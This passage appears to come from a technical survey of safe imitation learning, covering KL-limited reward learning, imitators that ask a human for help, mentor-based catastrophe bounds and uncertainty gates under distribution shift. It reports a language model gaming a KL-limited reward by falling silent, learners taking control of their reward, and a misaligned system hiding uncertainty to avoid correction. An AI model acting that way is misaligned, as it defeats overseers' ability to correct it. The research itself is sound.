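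GAINS, from Zhang and colleagues, adds a reward for success. It also explores cautiously to allow for operators' inconsistent timing. For each of several possible actions, it averages the lower part of the estimated range of returns, then chooses the action with the highest average.

Suppose one action returns 10 half the time and −1 half the time, while another always returns 4. The first has the higher average, 4.5. But if the method averages only the lowest 70% of outcomes, the first scores 2.1 and the second 4, so the robot takes the second. This rule makes the robot less likely to need an intervention, but the robot may also avoid a promising action that people have interrupted inconsistently.

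On a simulated task of arranging boxes, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues report as a 44% improvement over RLIF. People decided when to intervene, but trained programs supplied the corrective actions. For the two hardest tasks, including this one, the researchers had trained those programs with GAINS itself. The simulated results therefore test how the methods handle human timing, but provide little evidence about how they handle clumsy human corrections.

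In two real-robot tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, people decided both when to intervene and what actions to take. GAINS exceeded a 90% success rate on both tasks within 35 to 60 minutes. RLIF performed poorly on the USB task, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the operators could not see the socket well enough to intervene at the right moment.

On the two easier simulated tasks, a method that imitated the corrections more directly did about as well as GAINS and learned faster than the other methods. The corrections on these tasks came from reliable programs, so there was little to gain from being selective about when to imitate them.

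## What can be proved about learners that defer to a human when unsure

The evidence for deciding during training when to imitate comes mostly from experiments on particular robots and tasks. Other researchers have tried to prove that a learner stays safe if it defers to a person when unsure. They focus mostly on irreversible mistakes and on learners far more capable than today's robots. One dispute behind this work is whether a machine that only imitates is as safe as the person it copies.

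### Whether an imitator is as safe as the person

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, and a system that took total control and let everyone die would be imitating them very poorly.

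Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, had raised a worry about this kind of argument. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn some planning process when it imitates them, but probably not exactly the right one. For example, a person might plan only a few years ahead, while the model learns a planner with no such limit. That planner could seek money or control, because these help with almost any long-term goal. Krueger was very unsure how much this matters. Small imitation errors may be harmless, and designers might be able to restrict the model so it cannot learn to plan.

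Cohen answered in *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion from 2019, that a model that plans without limits would predict behaviour that people never show, so a learner that weights models by how well they predict would soon discard it. Cohen and Hutter add that a model has to fit all its data, and "People act like people, except in a few contexts where they act optimally" is a complicated way to explain data in which people always act like people.

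Krueger thought this a very good argument but had a different kind of learner in mind. A neural network might learn to plan in general first, and learn the limits and shortcuts of human planning only later. In between, it would be a capable planner without those limits. Cohen and Hutter reply that an advanced training algorithm will probably make any small change that improves the model's fit. Their reply concerns the end of training, so it is less reassuring about a system used before then. It also depends on the records including cases where a planner without those limits would have acted differently from a person.

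Another participant in *Just Imitate Humans?* objected that people are reasonably harmless only while they have little power over others. A large group of fast-running human copies would be in a situation no person has faced, and even perfect copies might behave badly there. Wei Dai shared this concern. Cohen expected copies of well-adjusted people to avoid disaster even in strange circumstances. He also proposed that the imitator hand a decision to real people whenever the expected information gain from their answer is high enough. That would help with copying errors but not with the people's own errors.

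### Holding a reward-seeking learner close to an imitator

Cohen and Hutter's argument covers systems that only imitate. A learner that also seeks reward has a reason to depart from the person, so designers often penalise it for doing so. Developers of language models commonly start with an imitator, a model trained to predict human text, and then train for reward while limiting how far the result can move from the imitator. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

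$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)},$$

where π is the learner's policy and β the imitator's. Its unit is the nat. If the learner always takes an action to which the imitator gives a probability of one in a thousand, the divergence is ln 1000, or 6.9 nats. If the imitator gives the action no probability at all, the divergence is infinite. For a whole run, the same formula applies to complete sequences of actions.

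*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this measure is better for safety than some alternatives, such as total variation distance, which measures how much probability the learner has moved from one set of actions to another. With a total variation limit of 0.1, a learner could give a probability of about 10% to something the person would never do. The paper proves that under such a limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely. If the reward is flawed and those actions are harmful, the limit does not exclude them, even when β is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

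A KL limit excludes anything β never does, but designers rarely have a perfect copy of the trusted person. They have an imitator, and staying close to the imitator doesn't guarantee that the learner stays close to the person. Suppose the person never presses a certain button, and the imitator presses it 1% of the time. The divergence from person to imitator is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, so the imitator is excellent by the usual standard. A learner that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes presses a button the person never presses.

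In a situation where it has never seen the person act, even a careful imitator like the one in this example should give some probability to many actions the person would never take, because it has no evidence against them. A reward-seeking learner can then choose whichever of those actions earns the most reward.

### Why more data hardly helps

Cohen and colleagues turned this into a theorem about an ideal imitator that considers every computer program as a possible description of the person. It gives each n-bit program an initial weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler descriptions start with more weight, and then updates the weights using Bayes' rule. No real computer could run this imitator, but it is a standard model of very careful and open-minded prediction.

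The proof starts with any program that describes the person well. Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the first time the learner receives a certain kind of message. Now edit the program so that it behaves as before until E happens, then searches for a policy whose expected score is above some target v and follows it. The edited program is longer by at most

$$\Delta = K(E)+K(U)+K(v\,\xi)+d$$

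bits. Here K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event, and K(U) the length of the shortest one that computes the score. The search also needs one number, the target v multiplied by the probability ξ that the imitator gave to everything so far, and K(vξ) is the length of the shortest program for it. The constant d covers the search itself.

The original program and the edited one make identical predictions until E happens, so data from before E cannot change their relative weight, and the edited program keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. The same edit works on every program the imitator considers, so when E happens, the imitator assigns a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to the person pursuing a high score from then on. A learner that adopts this policy diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits in total over the rest of its life.

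If Δ is 30, for example, the share is about one in a billion. Making that behaviour certain takes 30 bits, or about 21 nats, whether the learner then acts for a minute or a century. A total limit of 21 nats would not prevent it.

The amount of human data does not appear in the bound. More data only means that more of the simple events have already happened, so the simplest event that has not yet happened takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues proved that this event's complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions however much driving their developers record.

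The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy exists within the limit, but not that training would find it or that it would be harmful. To support the claim of harm, Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier arguments that a learner which nearly maximizes an imperfect reward will often do damage, in the worst case by taking control of the reward itself.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in practice by training a language model to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral, a model trained to predict text, was the imitator and also played the student. A separate program scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the learner received that score. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, or pieces of words. The learner could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 nats per conversation in some runs and 20 in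 others.

With an allowance of 20 nats, the learner found that when the teacher said nothing, the student said nothing back. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silent exchanges were so short that many fitted into one conversation. The learner also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. It used much of its allowance on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted further silence, so continuing used almost none of it. With 10 nats, the learner could not keep the conversation completely silent, but it still used nearly all its allowance trying to.

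An allowance of 10 nats lets the learner always do something that Mixtral would do in only one of e¹⁰ conversations, or about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a real teacher repeatedly answers with silence in even one of 22,000 conversations. If they are right, the learner was further from real people than from the imitator. Another language model that compared transcripts preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 10-nat learner 85% of the time and to the 20-nat learner 89% of the time.

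The effect did not weaken in longer conversations. With the same total allowance spread over more tokens, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat learner and rose for the 20-nat one. A small average penalty per token can therefore accompany a large and lasting change, so designers have reason to monitor the total.

The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because it had learned to earn much less reward. A silent teacher also does little harm. Silence is itself a simple behaviour, so the result doesn't test the theorem's assumption that high-scoring policies in general have short descriptions. It does support the idea that a learner can use some of its KL budget once to move an imitator into a simple, unhuman pattern, then stay there while using little more.

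### An imitator that asks with the probability left over

Two years earlier, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had designed an imitator that treats gaps in its knowledge differently. It keeps several plausible models of the person. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of those models gives:

$$\pi_i(a)=\min_{\pi'\in\Pi_\alpha}\pi'(a),\qquad \theta=1-\sum_a \pi_i(a).$$

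Π_α is the set of plausible models. The lowest probabilities that these models assign to each action usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the person to act with the remaining probability, θ.

Suppose there are two actions and two plausible models. One model gives the actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that either model gives it, so it takes the first action 60% of the time and the second 10% of the time. It asks the human the remaining 30% of the time.

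Unlike a gate based on entropy, this one doesn't keep triggering requests for help over harmless randomness. If every plausible model gives a driver an even chance of passing an obstacle on either side, the lowest probability any model gives each side is 0.5. The two add up to 1, so the imitator never asks for help.

The imitator ranks models by weight, which is how strongly it believes each one. It treats a model as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.1 and weights of 0.45, 0.45, 0.08 and 0.02, the first two models stay. The third drops out because it would need a weight of at least 0.098, and the fourth drops out too. With a smaller α, the imitator keeps more models, so it is safer but asks the human more often.

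If the true model of the person is among the plausible models, the probability that the imitator picks a given action without asking is never higher than the probability that the person would pick it. An action the person would never take therefore has zero probability, even when the imitator asks, because the person then chooses.

Other actions can become slightly more likely than they would be under the person alone. If the person's true probabilities in the example are 0.9 and 0.1, the imitator takes the second action 10% of the time and asking the person adds another 3%, for 13% in total. This raises an action's probability by a factor of at most 1 + θ. But these factors multiply over thousands of steps, so the imitator also has to stop asking before long.

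### How often it asks, and what stays unlikely

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the questions do become rarer. If w is the weight the imitator gave to the true description at the start, |A| the number of actions and θ_t the chance of asking at step t, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{\,3}\Big]\le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

Because the sum is finite, the chance of asking must shrink towards zero, but the total number of questions may be infinite. If θ_t were 1/√t, for instance, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, and the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

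They also proved that the true description stays among the plausible models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The other safety results depend on it staying there, so designers want α to be far below w, but a small α makes the bound on questions much looser.

The theorem about rare events concerns anything that would be unlikely if the person acted the whole time. Let p be that probability over t steps, and let s be the right-hand side of the bound above. The chance that the event happens under the imitator, with the true description still plausible, is at most

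$$\frac{t^2 s}{\Big(\ln\frac{t^2 s}{27p}-3\ln\ln\big(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\big)\Big)^3}.$$

This bound approaches zero as p does, so events that are unlikely enough under the person stay unlikely under the imitator. But the bound falls very slowly. With 1,000 steps and an s of only 1,000, it doesn't drop below 1 until p is less than about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so it guarantees nothing about a one-in-a-million accident. At practical scales, the guarantee is useful only for events the person would never cause.

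In a small test, the imitator did far better than the bounds guarantee. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and the agent picks the features at random with probabilities that suit the client. A client leaves once the pattern of recommendations clearly doesn't match their tastes.

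The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent, with α set at 10⁻¹⁴. After 1,000 steps, the plausible models' estimates of the chance of one recommendation still ranged from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator used 0.11. Over 32,768 steps, it asked the agent about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. A client needed a recommendation in about three of every eight steps, so the agent handled roughly 4% of the requests.

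If all the models started with equal weight, the theorem's upper bound for this test would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum it bounds cannot exceed the number of steps. The proof therefore shows that questions eventually become rare but gives no usable estimate of how many there will be. The test shows that they can become rare quickly when the true description is one of the candidates, as the researchers ensured here.

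### Combining the asking imitator with reward

The same imitator can replace the ordinary one in a limit on KL divergence. Its probabilities are never higher than the person's, so a learner's divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the person. Cohen and colleagues point out that any learner within the limit for the imitator is therefore within the same limit for the person, which the ordinary imitator did not guarantee.

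In the two-model example, an imitator that averaged the models would give the second action a probability of 0.25. A learner that took that action every time would have a divergence of ln 4, or 1.4 nats, from this imitator. Measured against the lowest probability, 0.1, the same behaviour has a divergence of 2.3 nats. A limit of 2 nats would therefore permit the behaviour if divergence were measured against the average, but not against the lowest probability.

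If the plausible models disagree completely, no action satisfies the limit, because the lowest probability they assign to each action is zero and the divergence would be infinite whatever the learner did. The learner must then be able to decline to act and ask the human instead. The limit also rules out better methods that no human would use. Cohen and colleagues accept this restriction and expect performance somewhat better than human but well short of the best possible.

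### Avoiding catastrophe with a mentor

Those proofs require the designer to list possible descriptions of the person and assign each a starting weight. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use similarity between situations instead. At each step the learner either acts or asks a *mentor*, their word for a demonstrator who is on call. Let μ_t be the chance that the action at step t avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of these numbers, and the learner's *regret* is how far it falls short of the mentor:

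$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(\text{mentor's action})-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(\text{learner's action}).$$

The learner never observes these chances, since in real life people see only whether a catastrophe happened. It learns entirely from the mentor's answers. To apply those answers to other situations, Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one as the mentor's own choice there. The extra risk is at most L times the distance between the situations.

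Even with this assumption, asking only occasionally can fail. In the researchers' example, situations lie along a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. Knowing the right action in one section gives no information about the next, so a learner that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections.

With L = 1, a wrong guess adds an average risk of one in 40,000. Over a million steps the learner makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, whereas the mentor would have avoided it with certainty. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that the same construction works against every learner that asks on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero, because they can always choose a number of sections between the number of questions and the number of steps. In the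 worst case, a learner must keep asking at a steady rate or face almost certain catastrophe.

The construction works only if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated. Much better guarantees are possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known set that is learnable in the ordinary sense. One version of this condition is that some learner, told the right answer after every guess, makes at most a fixed number of mistakes, whatever situations it meets.

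For such mentors, Plaut, Zhu and Russell give an algorithm that keeps a list of candidate policies and puts more weight on those that have agreed with the mentor. At each step it draws a candidate policy and looks up the action that policy would take. It then finds the nearest situation in which it asked the mentor and the mentor took that action. If that situation is too far from the current one, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random from time to time to update the weights. Chernova and Veloso's simulated driver used a similar distance check in 2009, without a proof.

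The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits how much each one adds to the risk. If L is 0.1 and the learner acts only within a distance of 0.01, a mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk, so 50 mistakes add at most 5 percentage points. For longer runs, the designer sets a smaller distance, which reduces the risk added by each mistake faster than the number of mistakes grows. As the planned length of the run increases, both the total regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks a question approach zero.

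### Earning reward when errors are permanent

A learner that avoids catastrophe may still achieve nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to learners that also have to earn reward. Its simplest example has two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing indicates which is which, so a learner without help can't do better than guess.

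Some earlier definitions of regret compared the learner with the mentor only in the situations the learner reached. Under those definitions, a learner that makes a mistake and ends up where every action is equally bad incurs no further regret. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the reward the learner gets along its own path with the reward the mentor gets along the mentor's path, so the reward lost after an early mistake still counts.

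Their proof divides the difference into the loss from reaching worse situations than the mentor would and the loss from taking worse actions in those situations. They show that any algorithm which keeps total irreversible damage low in the catastrophe problem also keeps both losses low. If that damage is at most R, the difference in reward over T steps is at most (T + 1)R. With their algorithm R shrinks as T grows, so the average loss per step approaches zero. The number of questions grows roughly as

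$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

The number of questions depends heavily on the number of dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, a learner would ask about 32,000 questions in a million steps with one dimension, 534,000 with ten and 934,000 with a hundred. With ten dimensions, the share of steps with questions would not fall to 1% until about 10⁴⁴ steps. Many of these questions are needed to cover the whole space, and Plaut and colleagues expect that a learner starting from a set of recordings would ask considerably fewer.

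### The mentor's own errors remain

All these guarantees compare the learner with its human mentor. If the mentor has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 10,000 steps is 63%. A learner that matches the mentor exactly has zero regret and the same 63% chance. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to build the system.

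The asking imitator likewise repeats a habitual mistake, such as the gripper tilt, without asking, because every plausible model predicts it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's guarantee covers events the person would never cause, so it protects against new kinds of error but not habitual ones.

A learner can sometimes do better than its mentor. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the learner's reward approaches the best possible, even though the mentor's does not. This fits the evidence from robot training, where learning from reward corrects people's clumsiness if the learner can try alternatives. But the proof assumes a limited number of situations and possible worlds, and a mentor who takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

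The proofs also assume that the mentor's behaviour doesn't depend on being asked, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda need for their theorem on rare events. But the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study did behave differently when the system deferred to them. The learner also asks mostly in strange situations, so the worry that people are unreliable in extreme circumstances applies to the mentor as much as to a copy.

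### What stands between the proofs and working systems

Nobody knows how to compute the asking imitator for a large model. Designers could train several models and use the lowest probability any of them assigns, much as existing gates use an ensemble. Cohen and colleagues call this a possible step forward but hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe could happen, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant explanation of the person's behavior. The ensemble would not catch an error that all its models share.

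The guarantee also requires one of the candidate models to describe the person exactly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, because any computer model will differ somewhat from a real human. They think a close approximation might be enough but have not proved it. They also have no general advice on choosing α, since that requires estimating how much weight the true model had at the start.

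Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. Building its list of candidate policies takes too much computation. The learner must also measure the distance between situations perfectly, and in a way that reflects risk. In their example, two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres across, are probably about equally dangerous. But if doctors had found that the danger jumps at 3 millimetres, the measure would have to place them far apart.

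A learner that measured distance perfectly could detect every unfamiliar situation, but existing detectors fall well short of that. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes experiments in which some established detectors did no better than asking for help at random. People may also answer too slowly, so he wants learners to wait or switch to a safe fallback until help arrives.

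A capable learner with goals of its own might also hide its uncertainty to avoid being corrected. Plaut accepts that a misaligned system would probably do this. He wants designers to build asking for help into training, so that the learner stays unsure of its objective and has a reason to ask. He does not propose it as a way to detect a system that is already misaligned.

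## How gates perform when conditions change

The guarantees for learners with a mentor require the learner to recognise every unfamiliar situation. In practice, a gate has only an uncertainty score and a threshold, and designers usually set the threshold under familiar conditions. Researchers have tested such gates under changed conditions in games, in simulation and on real robots. The gates' performance depended largely on whether the score responded to the change that mattered.

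### Three kinds of shift

A learner's own small errors can lead it into unfamiliar situations even if its environment hasn't changed. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from a shift in the world, which comes from disturbances and from flaws in the model used to build the policy. Such a shift can occur even if the learner copies its demonstrator perfectly. The human source can also change, for example when a new operator takes over or the same one changes technique.

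Suppose a designer sets the threshold so that 5% of the scores recorded during demonstrations exceed it. Once the learner drifts off the demonstrated path, its scores rise and the gate opens more often than planned, though the extra openings are usually justified. Setting the threshold from the learner's own attempts, as conformal calibration does, takes its usual errors into account.

A change in the environment can raise uncertainty scores everywhere. If the scores follow a bell curve and 5% of them are above the threshold, raising them all by one standard deviation increases that share to 26%, and raising them by two increases it to 64%. Many of the resulting requests for help are unnecessary if the policy can cope with the new conditions. The change may also leave the scores as they were, in which case the gate stays closed while the learner fails.

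A gate's uncertainty score often depends only on the situation and the learner, so it doesn't change when the human source does. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), a robot learns to wipe away a line drawing with a straight stroke, and the expert later switches to a zigzag. Several policies trained on straight strokes would still agree with one another, so a gate based on their disagreement would stay closed. The paper's method updates the robot's uncertainty estimate during use whenever the expert gives feedback, so it needs some feedback even when the estimated uncertainty is low.

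A learner can handle some shifts without a person's help. In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) train a simulated drone to match both the expert's actions and how those actions change with the situation, which limits drift from the drone's own errors. A separate low-level controller estimates and counteracts disturbances. The controller helps the drone carry out its intended movement, but it would not help a learner pursuing the wrong goal.

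### A coin in the wrong place

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin, which earns a reward of 10. Every other outcome earns 0. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues trained a learner on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The learner tended to jump over the coin and keep running right.

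The learner could then ask for help. A second learner, trained on levels with the coin in varying places, stood in for the human expert and chose the next action each time the gate opened. Every experiment covered 1,000 levels.

Five of the gates used the learner's action probabilities or the raw scores behind them. They opened when, for example, the entropy was high or the learner gave its best action a low probability. Two others used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that trains a network to map familiar observations close to a central point, then measures how far a new observation falls from that point. One applied it to the game image, and the other to the learner's internal representation of the image, taken from the second-to-last layer of its network. Each of the seven gates used a percentile of its scores on the training levels as its threshold.

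The learner did better with any of the gates than on its own. The five gates based on action uncertainty performed about equally well, and Deep SVDD on the image did only slightly better. Deep SVDD on the internal representation had a clearer advantage. But a learner that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step, did significantly better than with any of the gates based on action uncertainty and about as well as with those using Deep SVDD.

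The gates based on action uncertainty mostly triggered requests for help at the right-hand wall, after the learner had passed the coin. They rarely did so when the learner came across the coin in the middle of a level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the learner may have become uncertain only when it reached the wall and the level did not end.

With the threshold at the 20th percentile of training scores, the learner asked for help on close to 20% of steps in the new levels, and request rates at the other thresholds matched their percentiles just as closely. The scores had therefore hardly changed overall, even though the learner was now failing at its task, so monitoring only the request rate would not have revealed the failure.

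Random requests probably did well because they were spread throughout the level. If the learner takes 20 steps to approach and pass the coin, and asks on a random 10% of steps, there is an 88% chance that it asks at least once during those 20. A gate that makes requests only at the wall would make none during those steps. Random timing also provided much of the benefit in Chen and colleagues' tests of when to request demonstrations during training.

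Trinh and colleagues trained two more gates by reinforcement learning on the new levels to see how much better a gate could do. Designers can't normally do this, because they don't have the new conditions in advance. One gate used the game image and the other used the learner's internal representation. Both did far better than asking at random, and better than the expert playing alone.

| Input to the gate | Requests when the coin was present | Requests when it was absent |
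|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Learner's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The gate that received the image learned to hand control to the expert when the coin appeared. The gate that received the internal representation handed over control near ledges, whether or not a coin was there. In many of these levels the coin sat on a ledge, so the expert's help with the jump often led to the coin.

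Trinh and colleagues conclude that the learner's internal representation does not include the coin. In training, running right always led to the coin, so the learner could earn full reward without recognising it. If the representation lacks the coin, no threshold on a score computed from that representation can respond to it. The evidence is indirect, since a gate might also fail to respond to a coin that is in the representation if asking for help near ledges already worked well. But their conclusion would also explain why the gates based on action uncertainty opened so late.

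The experiment covers one game and one kind of change. The expert helped for only one step at a time, and the learner did not learn from the help. Requests carried no penalty, so the results compare gates that ask equally often but don't show how often a gate should ask.

### A comparison across 19 environments

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test on a much larger scale in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench (short for "yield and request control"), has 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five simulated robot-arm tasks. The test versions have larger mazes, harder levels or objects with new shapes and colours. The researchers compared 23 methods and evaluated more than 2,600 gates.

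Each request had a price. On a step where the expert acted, the system's reward was

$$r=R(s,a)-\alpha\bar R,$$

where R(s, a) is the ordinary reward, R̄ the expert's average reward per step and α a price between 0 and 1. If the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, R̄ is 0.1. With α = 0.4, handing over 30 steps then costs 1.2 points. At α = 1, a system that always relies on the expert earns about nothing. Danesh and colleagues scored each gate over a range of prices, because the cost of a person's time varies from one use to another.

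Even the most successful methods each came first in only three of the 19 environments. A fixed rule, such as always asking, never asking or tossing a coin at each step, did best in five. Asking at random at a well-chosen rate beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

#### Choosing a gate without test data

A designer has to choose a threshold before conditions change and, in this benchmark, before the learner has worked with the expert. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate that collaboration on the original training tasks. They train a weaker version of the learner, by halving its training in the mazes and games or giving it 10 demonstrations instead of 100 in the robot tasks. The weaker version takes the learner's role, and the fully trained learner takes the expert's. The designer tries thresholds at every tenth percentile of the scores and keeps the one that earns the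 most reward.

The rehearsal requires a rough estimate of how badly the learner will do in the new conditions. The weak version's score could be at most half the full learner's score on the training tasks and at most five times the full learner's score on the test tasks. The researchers left out environments where they could not meet these limits, including many where they had seen the rehearsal work poorly, so the results come from cases that suited the method.

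It worked well in those cases. Choosing thresholds with full knowledge of the test conditions hardly improved results, except in CoinRun and one other game. Replacing the gates with ones trained by reinforcement learning on the test conditions raised performance substantially in 10 of the 19 environments.

Danesh and colleagues conclude that the gates' main weakness is their simplicity, since a threshold on one score cannot express a complicated rule about when to ask. That may be right, but the replacement gates had also been trained with the real expert in the new conditions, which may explain some of the gap. A more flexible gate trained only on the old conditions might not close it.

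#### Results by type of signal

Confidence scores based on the learner's action probabilities significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, most clearly in the games and robot tasks. Danesh and colleagues therefore suggest trying these scores, which need little computation, before a complex anomaly detector, especially if the change affects the learner's behaviour more than the appearance of its surroundings. But Deep SVDD did better in the earlier CoinRun test, even though moving the coin changes only a small part of the picture. A designer therefore can't safely assume that either method will do better on a new task.

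Simple gates came close to the best achievable performance in three environments. In one maze, the learner had to cross a gap in a field of lava, and its confidence fell near the edge, where mistakes were fatal. In another, it had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The third environment was a climbing game, where confidence scores separated familiar obstacles from new kinds of gap.

The ordinary gates did worst on the robot-arm tasks. On the easiest of the five, packing pairs of objects into boxes, the best ordinary gate scored 0.73, while the weakest gate trained on the test conditions scored 0.83. On the other four, the gates trained on the test conditions led by at least 21% to 40%, depending on the task.

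Among the gates trained on the test conditions, those that received the raw observation did better in 15 of the 19 environments than those that received only the learner's internal features or action probabilities. This fits the explanation for CoinRun that a learner trained only to do a task alone may never develop the information a gate needs. Danesh and colleagues recommend giving the gate the raw observation unless it is hard to model and the internal features are rich, and they call for work on gates that can represent more complicated rules. All their experts were programs, and they note that real people vary more and have their own biases.

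### Stopping where good explanations disagree

Goel and colleagues' algorithm, SeqRejectron, detects unfamiliar situations differently. Suppose two driving policies match every recording of a person driving on dry roads. One steers by the curve of the road, and the other also slows down when the road looks white. On the first icy bend they choose different actions, and the recordings cannot show which one the driver would have chosen, so SeqRejectron stops the learner there.

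The algorithm first picks one policy π₀ that fits the demonstrations, and this is the one the learner follows. It then picks a small set Φ of other policies that fit them equally well, called validators. The learner stops at step

$$\tau=\min\{h:\ \pi_h(s_h)\neq\pi_{0,h}(s_h)\ \text{for some}\ \pi\in\Phi\},$$

the first step h at which any validator would choose a different action. If they all agree throughout, it finishes the task.

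Using every policy that fits the demonstrations as a validator would make the learner stop almost anywhere outside the demonstrated situations, since some of those policies behave strangely there. SeqRejectron therefore chooses its validators using recordings of the expert in the new conditions. These recordings need to show only the situations, not the actions. For example, dashcam footage from a new city shows where competent drivers go but not how they turn the wheel.

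On each new recording, each policy that fits the demonstrations first disagrees with π₀ at some point. One of these policies is the expert's, but nobody knows which, so the algorithm looks for validators that, for every policy, would stop the learner no later than that point on nearly all the recordings. The learner will therefore usually stop before it does something the expert would not. Goel and colleagues proved that if late stops are acceptable on a fraction ρ of recordings on average, about 1/ρ validators are enough however long the task is, so a limit of 5% requires about 20.

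#### Two guarantees and their price

SeqRejectron guarantees that the learner rarely stops under the original conditions. It also guarantees that, under the new conditions, the learner performs on average about as well before stopping as the expert would have over the same stretch. Both guarantees are necessary because a learner could meet the first by never stopping, while one that always stops would be safe but useless.

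Let m be the number of demonstrations and of new recordings, |Π| the number of policies the learner can choose from and δ the chance that the guarantees fail. With suitable settings, the stopping rate and the extra cost, as a share of the largest possible cost, are both at most

$$6\sqrt{\frac{6k\ln|\Pi|}{m}},\qquad k=\lceil\log_2(5/\delta)\rceil.$$

With a million possible policies and δ = 0.05, k is 7. Bringing both quantities below 10% then takes about 2.1 million demonstrations and as many new recordings. The main theoretical advance is that the formula does not depend on the length of the task, but it requires far more data than a robotics team could collect. The proof also assumes that the expert's policy is one of the candidates. An extension drops this assumption and allows different experts in the old and new conditions, but its guarantees weaken as the mismatch grows.

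Some experts choose partly at random, so validators may differ slightly from π₀ at every step without this meaning much. In such cases SeqRejectron adds up the differences and stops when the total exceeds a budget θ. The difference between two sets of action probabilities p and q is

$$d^2(p,q)=1-\sum_a\sqrt{p(a)\,q(a)}.$$

If π₀ gives two actions probabilities of 0.5 each and a validator gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the difference is about 0.005. With a budget of 0.1 for the total difference, the learner stops at the 20th such step. Randomness that both policies share adds nothing to the total.

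#### Tests with a practical version

Goel and colleagues tested an approximate version with 30 demonstrations per task. The experts were programs trained under both the old and the new conditions. When the learner stopped, the expert took over for the rest of the attempt. Without using any results from the new conditions, the researchers chose the smallest budget that led to handovers in at most 5% of 100 fresh attempts under the original conditions. In the table, "gap closed" is the fraction by which handovers reduced the difference in score between the expert and the learner alone.

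| Task | Change | Gap closed | Handovers under original conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walking | Motors at 40% of normal torque | 51% | 1.6% |

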